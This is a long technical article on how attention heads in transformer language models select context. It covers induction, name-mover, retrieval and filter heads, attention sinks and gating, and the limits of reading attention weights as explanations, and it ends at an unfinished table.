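sum over *t* of [*a*(*t*) − *â*(*t*)] × *v*(*t*) + sum over *t* of *â*(*t*) × [*v*(*t*) − *μ*(*t*)]

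In Maria's story, the first sum includes the extra attention to "pot", and the second includes any information in the value at "pot" about this particular pot, such as that the key is under it.

To see when these departures matter, Adler and colleagues replaced attention at the last token of several kinds of prompt. In GPT-2, the loss rose by 9.2 when the answer depended on a repeated sequence of random tokens, meaning the probability of the right token typically fell by a factor of about 10,000. The loss rose by 9.9 when five worked examples showed the task, and by 2.4 on ordinary web text. It fell by 0.8 on random tokens with no repetition, where there was nothing useful to find.

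The size of a head's departure from its average is a less reliable guide to whether it is responding to relevant context. GPT-2's heads departed from their averages as much on unrepeated random tokens as on ordinary text, probably because random sequences differ so much from the corpus used to compute the averages. A large departure can therefore simply reflect unusual input.

The departures can still contain information that affects the answer. Adler and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B examples of opposites, such as "hot: cold", and recorded how selected heads departed from their averages. When they added these differences to the model's hidden state on a prompt without examples, the model gave the right opposite up to 82% of the time. Accuracy depended heavily on which heads they chose. For capital cities, it was 91% with one way of choosing heads and 1% with another.

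They also ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by how far their average output for each token departed from the prediction. The top 20 were a mixed group:

- Five move information about position in the text, three of them from the very first token.
- Five are "name movers", which earlier research had found copying names from earlier in a sentence.
- Four carry other content. In one of these, the eight largest departures all pointed to words about the document's topic, such as baseball teams in a passage about a baseball player.
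- Three are induction heads.
- Three have no clear role.

The ranking therefore picks out heads that respond to the particular text, but not all of them find relevant content. In a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the heads with the largest departures often behaved like induction heads. The correlation between departure and induction behavior was near zero until step 256, peaked at 0.71 when induction heads formed, and later declined as other kinds of head developed.

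Heads that always attend to the previous token are near the bottom of the ranking. The averages predict such a head badly in any one text because they don't include word order, but over many texts its output averages out to a bigram statistic. Induction heads use information from these heads. Adler and colleagues suggest that retrieving something from a text takes two stages, with early heads applying the same rule at every position and later heads using the results in a way that depends on the text. In Maria's story, early heads could add information about the surrounding words to the hidden states at both "pot" and "bus". A later head would then have to pick the noun whose sentence mentions the key.

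## Attention heads that find and copy relevant context

To choose "pot", a head needs a way to tell it from "bus". Researchers have found heads that select words by several methods. The simplest are induction heads, which work like the copying program in the first section.

### Copying what came next

An induction head depends on a second head in an earlier layer. At the last "green" in Maria's story, the two work together in three steps:

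1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the hidden state of the token after it. The hidden states at "pot" and "bus" now both contain the information that "green" came just before.
2. In the later layer, the induction head's query at the last "green" matches positions that come right after a "green". The keys at "pot" and "bus" fit it equally well.
3. The head passes on the values from both positions, which makes both "pot" and "bus" more likely as the next word.

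*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the first step is necessary because "pot" and the last "green" initially share no information. The result is the even split from the first section, with a weight of 0.47 on each noun.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by a test in which the model sees a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Corpus statistics don't help predict random tokens, so the head must be using the prompt.

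"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) reports experiments on 34 transformers, including more than 50,000 head ablations. The researchers measured how well a model uses its context by the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. This difference grew suddenly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads could form also shifted when the improvement occurred. Ablating the heads in small models greatly reduced the benefit of context. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

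Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might account for most of what models learn from their prompts, including worked examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. They then replaced the head's output with this average while the model processed a prompt whose examples had shuffled answers. If this made the right answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

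Yin and Steinhardt first found that ablating either kind of head made the models worse at learning from ten examples. But function vector heads also tend to score fairly high on the induction test, and vice versa. So they ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt performance about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still hurt performance a lot.

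The results were different for the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this measure more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models got larger. Copying repeated sequences therefore helps models predict ordinary text, but it is not the main way larger models work out a task from examples. Copying may also help them learn to do this, because many function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

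### Choosing between two names

An induction head promotes the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. This fails on the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to ___". The last word, "to", was followed earlier by "the", so an induction head would promote "the", but the right answer is "Mary", the person receiving the drink.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes such sentences. They attributed most of the work to 26 heads, including three main groups:

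- *Duplicate-token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first, and add the information that this name has already occurred.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") attend from the last word to the second "John". Their output changes the queries of the next group so that they match "John" less well.
- *Name movers* attend from the last word to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

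The model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of more than 100,000 such sentences. The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers passed the hidden states of various names through the heads' output weights. The name passed in was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

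The researchers found the S-inhibition heads with *path patching*, which is activation patching along a single route through the network, here from an earlier head to the name movers' queries. They replaced the signal on that route with one from a sentence about three unrelated people. For four heads, this weakened the model's preference for "Mary", so those heads had been steering the name movers.

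The heads detect repeated names, and in every test sentence the only repeated name was the giver's. The model therefore picks the recipient, which looks like selection by grammatical role. If Ann had given the drink, no name would have been repeated for the duplicate-token heads to detect. In Maria's story, neither "pot" nor "bus" occurs twice before the blank, so this circuit would have no basis for choosing between them.

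The duplicate-token heads hardly respond to the rest of the text. Adler and colleagues could predict their attention almost perfectly from corpus averages, but they could not do this for the name movers. The selection comes from later heads combining simple signals from earlier ones. The account of the circuit is incomplete. It failed the most demanding tests Wang and colleagues set for it, and when they ablated the name movers, backup heads took over the copying.

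### Finding a sentence in a long text

A long prompt can contain thousands of candidates instead of two. In the standard test for this, called *needle in a haystack*, researchers insert a sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text and ask the model about that sentence. One needle recommends having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out as the best thing to do in San Francisco.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified *retrieval heads* using the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must retrieve a short passage (the needle) from a long text. A head gets credit for copying a token from the needle if it gives that token its largest attention weight when the model writes the same token. Its score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle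 scores 0.9. The researchers averaged these scores over about 600 tests per model.

Only 3–6% of the heads in each model scored above 0.1, and about half or more scored zero. When the researchers ablated the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 on the needle test. Ablating random heads had a much smaller effect. When only some retrieval heads were ablated, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out the park. When more were ablated, it wrote fluent but false answers, such as recommending the Golden Gate Bridge.

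Retrieval heads mattered little when a model answered directly from memory, but more when it reasoned step by step and had to return to details of the question. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a similar effect when models count items in a long text step by step. Ablating the heads that retrieve the next item harmed performance more than ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers, so the heads in those layers were not all equally important.

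The heads are already present in base models. Wu and colleagues compared base models with versions that had received chat training or further training on long texts, and found that their heads' scores had a correlation above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 for unrelated models. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34 of the 39 highest-scoring heads in an instruction-tuned Gemma model were also among the highest-scoring in its base version. So next-token training is enough to produce these heads, and most of them remain after post-training.

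Multimodal models can use many of the same retrieval heads for speech and on-screen text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, hid a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken or shown as text. Between 69% and 83% of the top retrieval heads were the same for both. In one model, ablating the retrieval heads reduced accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while ablating random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 96.9%.

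Models differ in how much they depend on their retrieval heads. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), ablating 87 of them in OLMo-2 reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, whereas ablating 58 in Qwen2.5 reduced it only to 58%. In both models, ablating the same number of random heads made no difference.

These experiments show that certain heads are necessary for copying from a long text, but the score doesn't explain why a head attends to the needle. Matching words might be enough to find it, since a question about the best thing to do in San Francisco shares several words with the needle. The copying rule would also exclude a head that finds the right passage but doesn't copy from it word for word.

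### Finding relevant text without copying it

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, dropped the requirement to copy. They scored each head by how much attention it gives from the question to the passages that people had marked as relevant:

score = (1 / number of question tokens) × sum of the attention weights from all question tokens to all relevant tokens

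If a question has three tokens that put 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention on the relevant passage, the head scores 0.2. The scoring used 70 realistic questions about long chat histories, where the other passages were more natural distractors than the filler in a needle-in-a-haystack test.

In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the 32 heads in the new set were also in the top 32 by the copying score. Ablating the new set caused almost complete failure on the needle test. Ablating the copying-score set did much less damage, even though researchers had used the needle test to find those heads.

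These heads' attention can also rank passages by relevance. The researchers used the top 16 heads to search the chat histories, scoring each passage by the attention it received minus the attention it received when the question was just "N/A". For this model, the ten highest-ranked passages included 91.8% of the relevant ones, compared with 79.2% for the better of two dedicated search models. The heads' attention therefore follows task relevance fairly closely, even though the base model learned only to predict text.

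A head that attends to the right passage may still contribute nothing to the answer. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, measured what each head passes on. They used NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question may share no words with the relevant passage. In their example, the head should attend to "Eiffel Tower" but make "Yuki" more likely. A position's contribution is

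contribution(*j*) = weight(*j*) × [transformed value(*j*) · output vector for the right answer]

where the transformed value is what the head would add to the residual stream if it attended only to position *j*. In their illustration, one head puts a weight of 0.30 on the right place but contributes almost nothing to the answer. Another puts only 0.08 there and contributes 1.3. A head's score is its total contribution from the needle minus its contribution from an equal length of other text.

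They then ablated the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with average ones. Before the ablation, the model scored 0.401 on NoLiMa, where 1 means perfect overlap with the right answer.

| Heads ablated in Qwen3-8B | NoLiMa score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 chosen by contribution to the answer | 0.000 |
| 50 chosen by attention alone, comparing needle with other text | 0.148 |
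| 50 chosen by literal copying | 0.292 |

The same ablation barely affected arithmetic or factual questions that the model could answer from memory, so it had not simply broken the model.

To test whether removing any heads that promote the right answer would make that answer less likely, Gema and colleagues ablated heads that promoted it mostly from text outside the needle. The score stayed near its original level. Choosing heads by contribution was not always better than choosing them by attention alone, though. In the largest Gemma model, ablating 20 heads chosen by attention did more damage than ablating 20 chosen by contribution.

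The distinction between attending to something and using it also matters for images. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads separately by whether they attend to the right image and by whether their output contains information about it. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings.

Translation is another case where copying isn't enough. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) asked models to find a needle in one language and answer in another. They looked for heads that attended to the word whose translation the model was writing. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the top 25 such heads lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 for ordinary retrieval heads. Some of that drop may be unrelated to finding information, because the ablation also made the model's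 language less coherent.

### Different heads for different words

Averaging a head's score over many tests can hide changes from one word to the next. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the copying test at every step as a model wrote its answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads passed at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads passed at least once. The sets for consecutive words had a similarity of only 0.28, on a scale from 0 (no heads in common) to 1 (identical sets).

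To test whether the changing sets of heads mattered, the researchers ran the model once at each step to see which heads were copying, discarded the result, and ran the step again with those heads ablated. This harmed performance far more than ablating the same number of heads with the best average scores. Ablating up to 20 of the active heads at each step reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, even though some of the usual retrieval heads became active in response.

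Part of this difference comes from how the heads were chosen. The ablated heads were the ones already attending to the exact word the model was about to write, so ablating them was likely to do the most harm. The experiment does show that a fixed list of retrieval heads leaves out many heads that take part in copying.

Lin and colleagues also found that the final hidden state at one step correlated strongly (0.93) with which heads copied at the next step, and they see this as evidence of planning. But a model halfway through copying a sentence will usually copy the next word too, so the correlation may just reflect the regularity of the task.

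### Strengthening attention to selected words

Researchers can also test these heads by amplifying what they select. *DYSCO* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a task in which a model follows a path through a long list of links. Each point on the path has exactly one outgoing link, so the model only needs to find that link at each step. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%.

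In most steps, the query-focused retrieval heads still ranked the right link in the top 5%. But the total attention they gave it fell sharply as the list grew, because their attention was split across much more text.

DySCO makes up for this each time the model writes a token. It first averages the attention of the retrieval heads and combines this average with their attention at earlier steps. It then selects the smallest set of tokens that together received at least 95% of that attention (or 97.5%, depending on the setting). Finally, it adds ln β to those tokens' scores in every head, which multiplies their weights by β before softmax normalizes all the weights to sum to one.

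If the retrieval heads selected only "pot" and β were 2, the head that gives "pot" and "bus" 0.47 each and "key" 0.06 would instead give 0.64 to "pot", 0.32 to "bus" and 0.04 to "key". If the retrieval heads also selected "bus", the weights for "pot" and "bus" would stay equal. The method can therefore only strengthen a selection that the retrieval heads have already made.

The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the path task and on LongBench v2, a set of questions that require reasoning over long documents.

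| Method | Path task, 16,000 tokens | LongBench v2, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 19% | 43.4% |
| DySCO | 33% | 51.2% |
| Random heads select the tokens | 20% | 47.0% |
| Tokens selected once and then kept | 23% | 47.5% |

On the path task, nearly all of the gain depended on using retrieval heads and letting the selection change at each step. On LongBench v2, random heads produced almost half of the gain, perhaps because they also pick up some information about relevance. With 32,000 tokens, the method raised the model's accuracy on the path task only from 1% to 2%, but it raised the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B from 21% to 33%.

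### Selecting by a stated condition

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-70B handles requests such as "find the fruit in this list" when the list comes before the question. They found heads in the middle layers whose query at the end of the prompt represents the condition that makes an item relevant, such as "is a fruit". Each item's key represents what kind of thing it is, so these heads attend to the items that meet the condition.

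To test this, they saved the heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and pasted them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. If the queries encode the condition, in this case being a fruit, the model should pick the fruit from the new list. It did so in 86% of cases.

The researchers chose these 79 heads using categories of objects, then tested the same heads on other conditions, again by moving queries from one list to another.

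| Condition | Share of cases in which the moved query determined the answer |
|---|---|
| Category of object | 86% |
| A person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| A person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

Filter heads apply many conditions about meaning, but not about sound. Moving the queries of an equal number of induction heads or function vector heads had almost no effect, so filter heads have a different role.

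Further tests support this explanation. The query worked 80% of the time when it came from a list with no matching item, so it carries the condition and not a particular answer. Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query that selected items of either kind 65% of the time. When the researchers moved the fruit query and swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78% of the time.

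One test of whether the model needs these heads was to cut them off from the list on questions it had answered correctly. Its accuracy at picking out an item fell to 22.5%, whereas cutting off random heads left it at 99.6%. Accuracy at counting the matching items fell only to 89.8%, and checking whether the list contained a match was also barely affected, so the model must have other ways of doing those tasks.

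The mechanism also works differently when the question comes before the list, and moving the queries then has almost no effect. Attention reaches only earlier positions, so the model can't check items as it reads them if the question comes after the list. If the question comes first, the model can mark matching items as it reads them and look for the mark later. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by planting a mark on a wrong item, using hidden states from a prompt in which that item was the right answer. They also replaced the states at the end of the prompt with ones from another question. When they did this in the early to middle layers, the model consistently chose the marked item, although it fitted neither question.

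Filter heads work much like the head in the first section, whose query included "has to do with where the spare key is". In the list experiments, though, a model can use what it learned in training, such as that apples are fruit. It can learn only from Maria's story that the key is under this particular pot, and it has to work out without being told that it should look for a hiding place. A similar head could choose "pot" if earlier layers had worked out both, but the list experiments don't test whether they do.

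### How well supported each kind of selection is

The evidence is strongest for selection by identity. Induction heads can copy sequences that appear in no corpus, and several research groups have shown that retrieval heads are necessary for copying from long texts. The evidence for selection by meaning is also causal and covers several model families, but different scoring methods still produce different lists of the heads responsible.

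The evidence for selection by a stated condition is unusually direct. Moving a query makes the model choose a different item, which researchers can predict in advance, whereas ablation shows only that a model fails without certain heads. But most of the evidence for this kind of selection comes from one model and from lists that precede the question. Selection by grammatical role is the least certain, because the name-mover circuit relies on repetition and the evidence for it comes from one small model.

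## What attention weights show about the context a model uses

Reading a model's attention weights is a simple but incomplete way to find out which context it used. Researchers often display the weights as a heat map, with the most attended words in the darkest colour. The example head in Maria's story gives "pot" a weight of 0.84, but how much "pot" affects the answer also depends on what the head passes on from that position and what later layers do with it.

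### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested older networks, LSTMs that read a text in both directions and then used one attention layer to combine the hidden states into a prediction, such as whether a film review was positive. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

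"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) measured each word's importance by removing it and checking how much the prediction changed. On film reviews, the correlation between this measure and the attention weights averaged only about 0.3, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. The paper also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. In one negative review, the network attended to "waste", but moving the attention to words such as "was" gave the same prediction.

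The weights matched the importance of words more closely in a simpler network that processed each word separately. This is probably because an LSTM's hidden state at "was" also contains information about "waste", so attending to a position isn't the same as attending to the word there. The same applies to transformers, whose hidden states also contain information from other words.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. They added that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

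The first test gave every word the same weight, to check whether the networks needed attention at all. On three of six datasets, this made almost no difference. For news topics, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. When a network does a task equally well with equal weights, its attention weights can't explain much about how it does that task. The largest drop was from 0.775 to 0.706, on identifying diabetes from hospital records.

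For the other datasets and one borderline case, they gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that reads each word separately. Some of these weights came from trained LSTMs, and others came from a network they trained to match the LSTMs' predictions with attention as different as possible from theirs.

| Weights given to the simple network | Film reviews | Short reviews | Diabetes | Anaemia |
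|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the trained LSTM | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From the deliberately different network | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The LSTM's weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, so they contained information about which words mattered. The deliberately different weights were much worse on three of the four. The two papers' results are compatible, because weights can show which words are important even if other words could have produced the same prediction.

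Equal attention weights reduce an LSTM's performance only slightly, partly because the LSTM has another way to move information between words. A standard transformer has only attention for this, and when Adler and colleagues replaced attention with corpus averages in trained models, the loss rose sharply. The 2019 results therefore don't show that transformers can do without learned attention.

### Attention sinks

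Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head must attend to something. If a head finds no match and gives each of three earlier tokens a score of 0, each token still gets a third of the weight, and the head adds an average of three irrelevant values to the residual stream.

Training can avoid this by giving one position a fairly high score and a value close to zero. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, which can serve as this position. If the marker has a score of 5 and the three other tokens have scores of 0, the marker takes 98% of the weight and the head adds almost nothing. If the score for "pot" then rises to 8, "pot" takes 95% of the weight and the head passes on its value. The marker is an *attention sink*, a position that receives much attention but contributes little information.

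Sinks take a large share of attention. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term, measured attention from the last token of 4,096-token texts. In all but the two lowest layers, more than half of that attention often went to the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token received almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B.

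The first token is a convenient sink because every later position can attend to it. As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains, its hidden state doesn't depend on the rest of the text because the first token can't attend to later ones. Its meaning matters little, and sinks form even in sequences of random tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key vector is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which gives it a high attention score. Its value vector is also short, so attending to it adds little to the head's output.

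Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much tokens mix. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the hidden states could become too similar to tell apart. To test this, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through Gemma 7B. The change affected the other hidden states much more when they removed the start marker. Their theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and they found both.

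They also describe a head in Gemma that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and attends to the start marker otherwise. The value vector at the start marker is the shortest in the text, and the one at the apostrophe is the longest. The head therefore works like an if–else rule that does almost nothing by default.

### Removing the sink

If heads attend to sinks because softmax forces them to attend to something, they should do so less when they can give every token little weight. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) trained two versions of GPT-2, one with ordinary softmax and one with a version whose weights can sum to less than one. The first token received 46% of attention with ordinary softmax and 4% with the modified version.

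Another method adds a learned sink score *b* to each head's softmax, with no token or value attached to it. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is the same as multiplying ordinary attention by a gate. If *Z* is the sum of exp(score) over the actual tokens, then

weight(*j*) = exp(score(*j*)) / [*Z* + exp(*b*)] = [exp(score(*j*)) / *Z*] × *Z* / [*Z* + exp(*b*)]

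The first factor is the ordinary softmax weight. The second is the gate, a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every token. In the example above, *b* is 5, so the gate is 0.02 when all three tokens score 0 and 0.95 when "pot" scores 8. The sink changes how much the head contributes but not the relative weights of the other tokens. Someone comparing "pot" with "bus" can therefore ignore the sink, but needs it to judge whether the head is contributing much.

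Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added explicit gates that multiply each head's output by values computed from the current hidden state. The first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Performance also improved, with a 15-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rising from 58.8% to 60.8%. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that gates remove sinks if the gates depend on the current hidden state, but not if they are fixed or depend only on position. This supports the idea that models without explicit gates learn to use sinks as gates.

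Gates make attention maps look cleaner, but a reader also has to check the gate values. A head can put nearly all its weight on "pot" and still contribute nothing if its gate is closed.

Some findings don't fully fit this explanation. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention, so softmax can't be the only cause of sinks in every kind of network. The researchers had to derive an equivalent attention matrix to measure this sink. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that sinks that look alike can have different functions, such as suppressing a head's output or sharing information between tokens.

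### Reading weights together with values

Gema and colleagues' contribution scores showed that a large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large effect. In the next example, the first number in each value vector makes "pot" more likely as the next word, and the second affects something else.

| Position | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Effect on "pot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.80 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.08) | 0 |
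| "pot" | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 |
| "bus" | 0.05 | (0, 6) | (0, 0.30) | 0 |

The start marker has most of the weight and the smallest contribution. The contribution from "bus" is as large as the one from "pot" because its value vector is long, but it points in a direction that doesn't affect this answer. Later layers might still use it for something else, so even this table shows only the head's direct effect.

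Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, found that some words systematically pass on stronger signals than others. Words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", tend to match the directions that a head transmits most strongly, while common words such as "he" are more likely to absorb information. The effect also depends on the receiving word. For example, a male name changed the model's hidden state for "he" more than for "she".

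A model can also give the same words almost the same attention and behave differently. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions not to use a particular word. Just before the answer, that word received 1.1% of the attention when the model went on to use it and 1.2% when the model avoided it, while "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. The overall attention pattern did not indicate whether the instruction would work, though these are averages over all heads and could hide a difference in a few important ones.

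### A census of attention in Mistral-7B

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put their attention while the model read 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels. The measurements covered 102,400 query positions. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, which in this count included the start marker, newlines, and the first 64 tokens. The table shows where the rest went.

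| Where the attention went | Share of attention outside sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token and nearby tokens, up to 64 back | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation further back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and the tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |

Content words more than 64 tokens back received only about 7% of all attention. Oskin found that function words that far back act much like attention sinks, receiving attention without helping to predict what comes next.

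The sinks affect the model, even though they contain little information. At two layers, Oskin took the attention that each head gave to sinks and spread it evenly over the previous 64 tokens. This harmed the model more than removing the head completely, because spreading the attention made the head add irrelevant information.

Oskin sorted attention into 12 operations, such as attending to the previous token or copying from an earlier occurrence, and found that most heads mixed several of them. The median head's most common operation accounted for only 23% of its attention outside sinks, and just one of the 1,024 heads came close to performing a single operation. The same head can perform several operations because different keys match best in different texts. The result also depends on the categories used. When Oskin merged the local operations into one, 191 heads counted as almost purely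 local. Labels such as "induction head" therefore describe something a head does, which may be a small part of what it does overall.

Oskin tested which attention helps predict the next word by turning attention into a copying rule. The rule finds the earlier occurrence of the current word that certain heads attend to, then copies the word that followed it. Adding this rule to a simple word-based predictor, using 16 heads that read distant content, raised the predictor's agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the occurrence from the text alone, for instance by the longest matching phrase, raised agreement by at most 1 point. Rules based on attention to the current or previous token raised it by less than 0.1 points. Local attention still matters because it helps build the hidden states that later heads match.

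Sometimes the 16 heads led to the right word and the longest-phrase rule did not. In about four out of five of those cases, the words just before the two occurrences didn't match at all. For example, after "to pay the", the heads picked out "to tell the coach" from the scene just before. Maria's story requires the same kind of choice, between two earlier uses of "green". Oskin didn't ablate these heads, so the evidence shows only that their attention agreed with the predictions of one model on text from novels.

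### Comparing attention with known evidence

Researchers can test attention more directly if they know which words a model used. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, gave five models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. One passage placed the headquarters of a Welsh football club in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have taken it from the passage, so a good explanation of the answer should rank that word near the top.

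Each method's score is the average of 1/rank, which is 1 if the answer word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When two passages gave different answers, the attention weights of an influential head in the last layer scored 0.162. Integrated gradients, which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each word, scored 0.436.

The best method, MechLight, scored 0.526 and also used the attention weights of a single head. It searched every layer for the head that most favoured the model's answer over the rival answer. Attention weights gave both the worst and the best results in this test, depending on how the researchers chose the head. MechLight requires the competing answers in advance, which a person with an ordinary question usually wouldn't have. In long texts, both MechLight and the simpler attention method tended to highlight the first passage even when the answer came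 from the second.

Allchin (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, compared attention with the effect of hiding parts of the context. In one task, the text gives several values for the same item and only the latest is correct. Small transformers trained on such tasks attended to at least one outdated value in every example. It took 13 to 15 of the 32 records in the text to account for 90% of their attention, although one or two records were usually enough for the right answer. Attention was much more reliable when only one record matched the question, and the most attended record was then the right one 99% of the time.

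Larger models also attended to outdated facts. Yi-1.5-9B answered every question about conflicting facts correctly, yet in 72% of cases it gave an outdated record more attention than the current one. Hiding the current record always changed its answer, while hiding a random record changed it only 1% of the time. In Maria's story, this would be like a head attending to both the pot and a hiding place she used last year, with later layers determining which one is current. Attention here picks out records that match the question, but a high weight doesn't mean the model relied on that record.

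### A stress test for head roles

Interventions on heads can be misleading as well. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three chat models on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and working out times. Four kinds of evidence could support the claim that a head represents the requested task:

- Ablating the head harms that task more than others.
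- A linear probe can read the task from the head's output.
- Restoring the head's original output repairs the damage.
- Moving the output into another prompt makes the model do the first prompt's task.

In Qwen2.5-7B, one head passed the first three tests for adding and subtracting times. Restoring its output while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the ablation damage. Quirke then moved its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The head had therefore carried general information from the prompt rather than an instruction to add.

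None of the heads passed the fourth test cleanly. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the result doesn't show that other components lack a transferable instruction. The method could detect such an instruction in some settings. A known task vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The filter heads that Sen Sharma and colleagues found had passed a similar test, since moving their queries carried a condition such as "is a fruit" into a new prompt. The evidence for the filter heads' role is therefore stronger than ablation and probing alone would provide.

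### What a model loses when it reads selected positions

Full attention compares each query with every earlier key, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. *Sparse attention* reduces this by reading only some positions. In one approach, a small network called a selector learns to choose those positions by imitating the attention of a full model. This tests whether attention weights show which context a model uses, because if they do, a selector that copies them should keep everything the model needs.

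Allchin tried this on a task in which one record points to a second, which points to a third containing the answer. The selector could keep three of the 32 records. The full models were at least 95% accurate, but with the selected records their accuracy ranged from 36% to 98%, depending on which model's attention the selector had imitated. In one of the worst cases, the selector always kept the first and last records and never the middle one. The model had used the middle record in an earlier layer, at an earlier position, so it no longer attended to that record at the answer. With a selector trained on the records known to be necessary, accuracy was 99–100%.

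Accuracy fell much less, to 94–100%, when each query in each layer could choose its own records, but the model had to keep the whole text in memory. Permanently discarding text based on attention at one point is riskier. Counting was harder still, and accuracy stayed at chance even when the model could read half of the records, including all those it needed to count.

A system can also select text without using attention weights. Oskin's system keeps the last 8,192 tokens and adds earlier sentences that share rare words with the question. The unmodified model can then attend to about 25,000 positions.

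| Test | Full attention | Recent text plus selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
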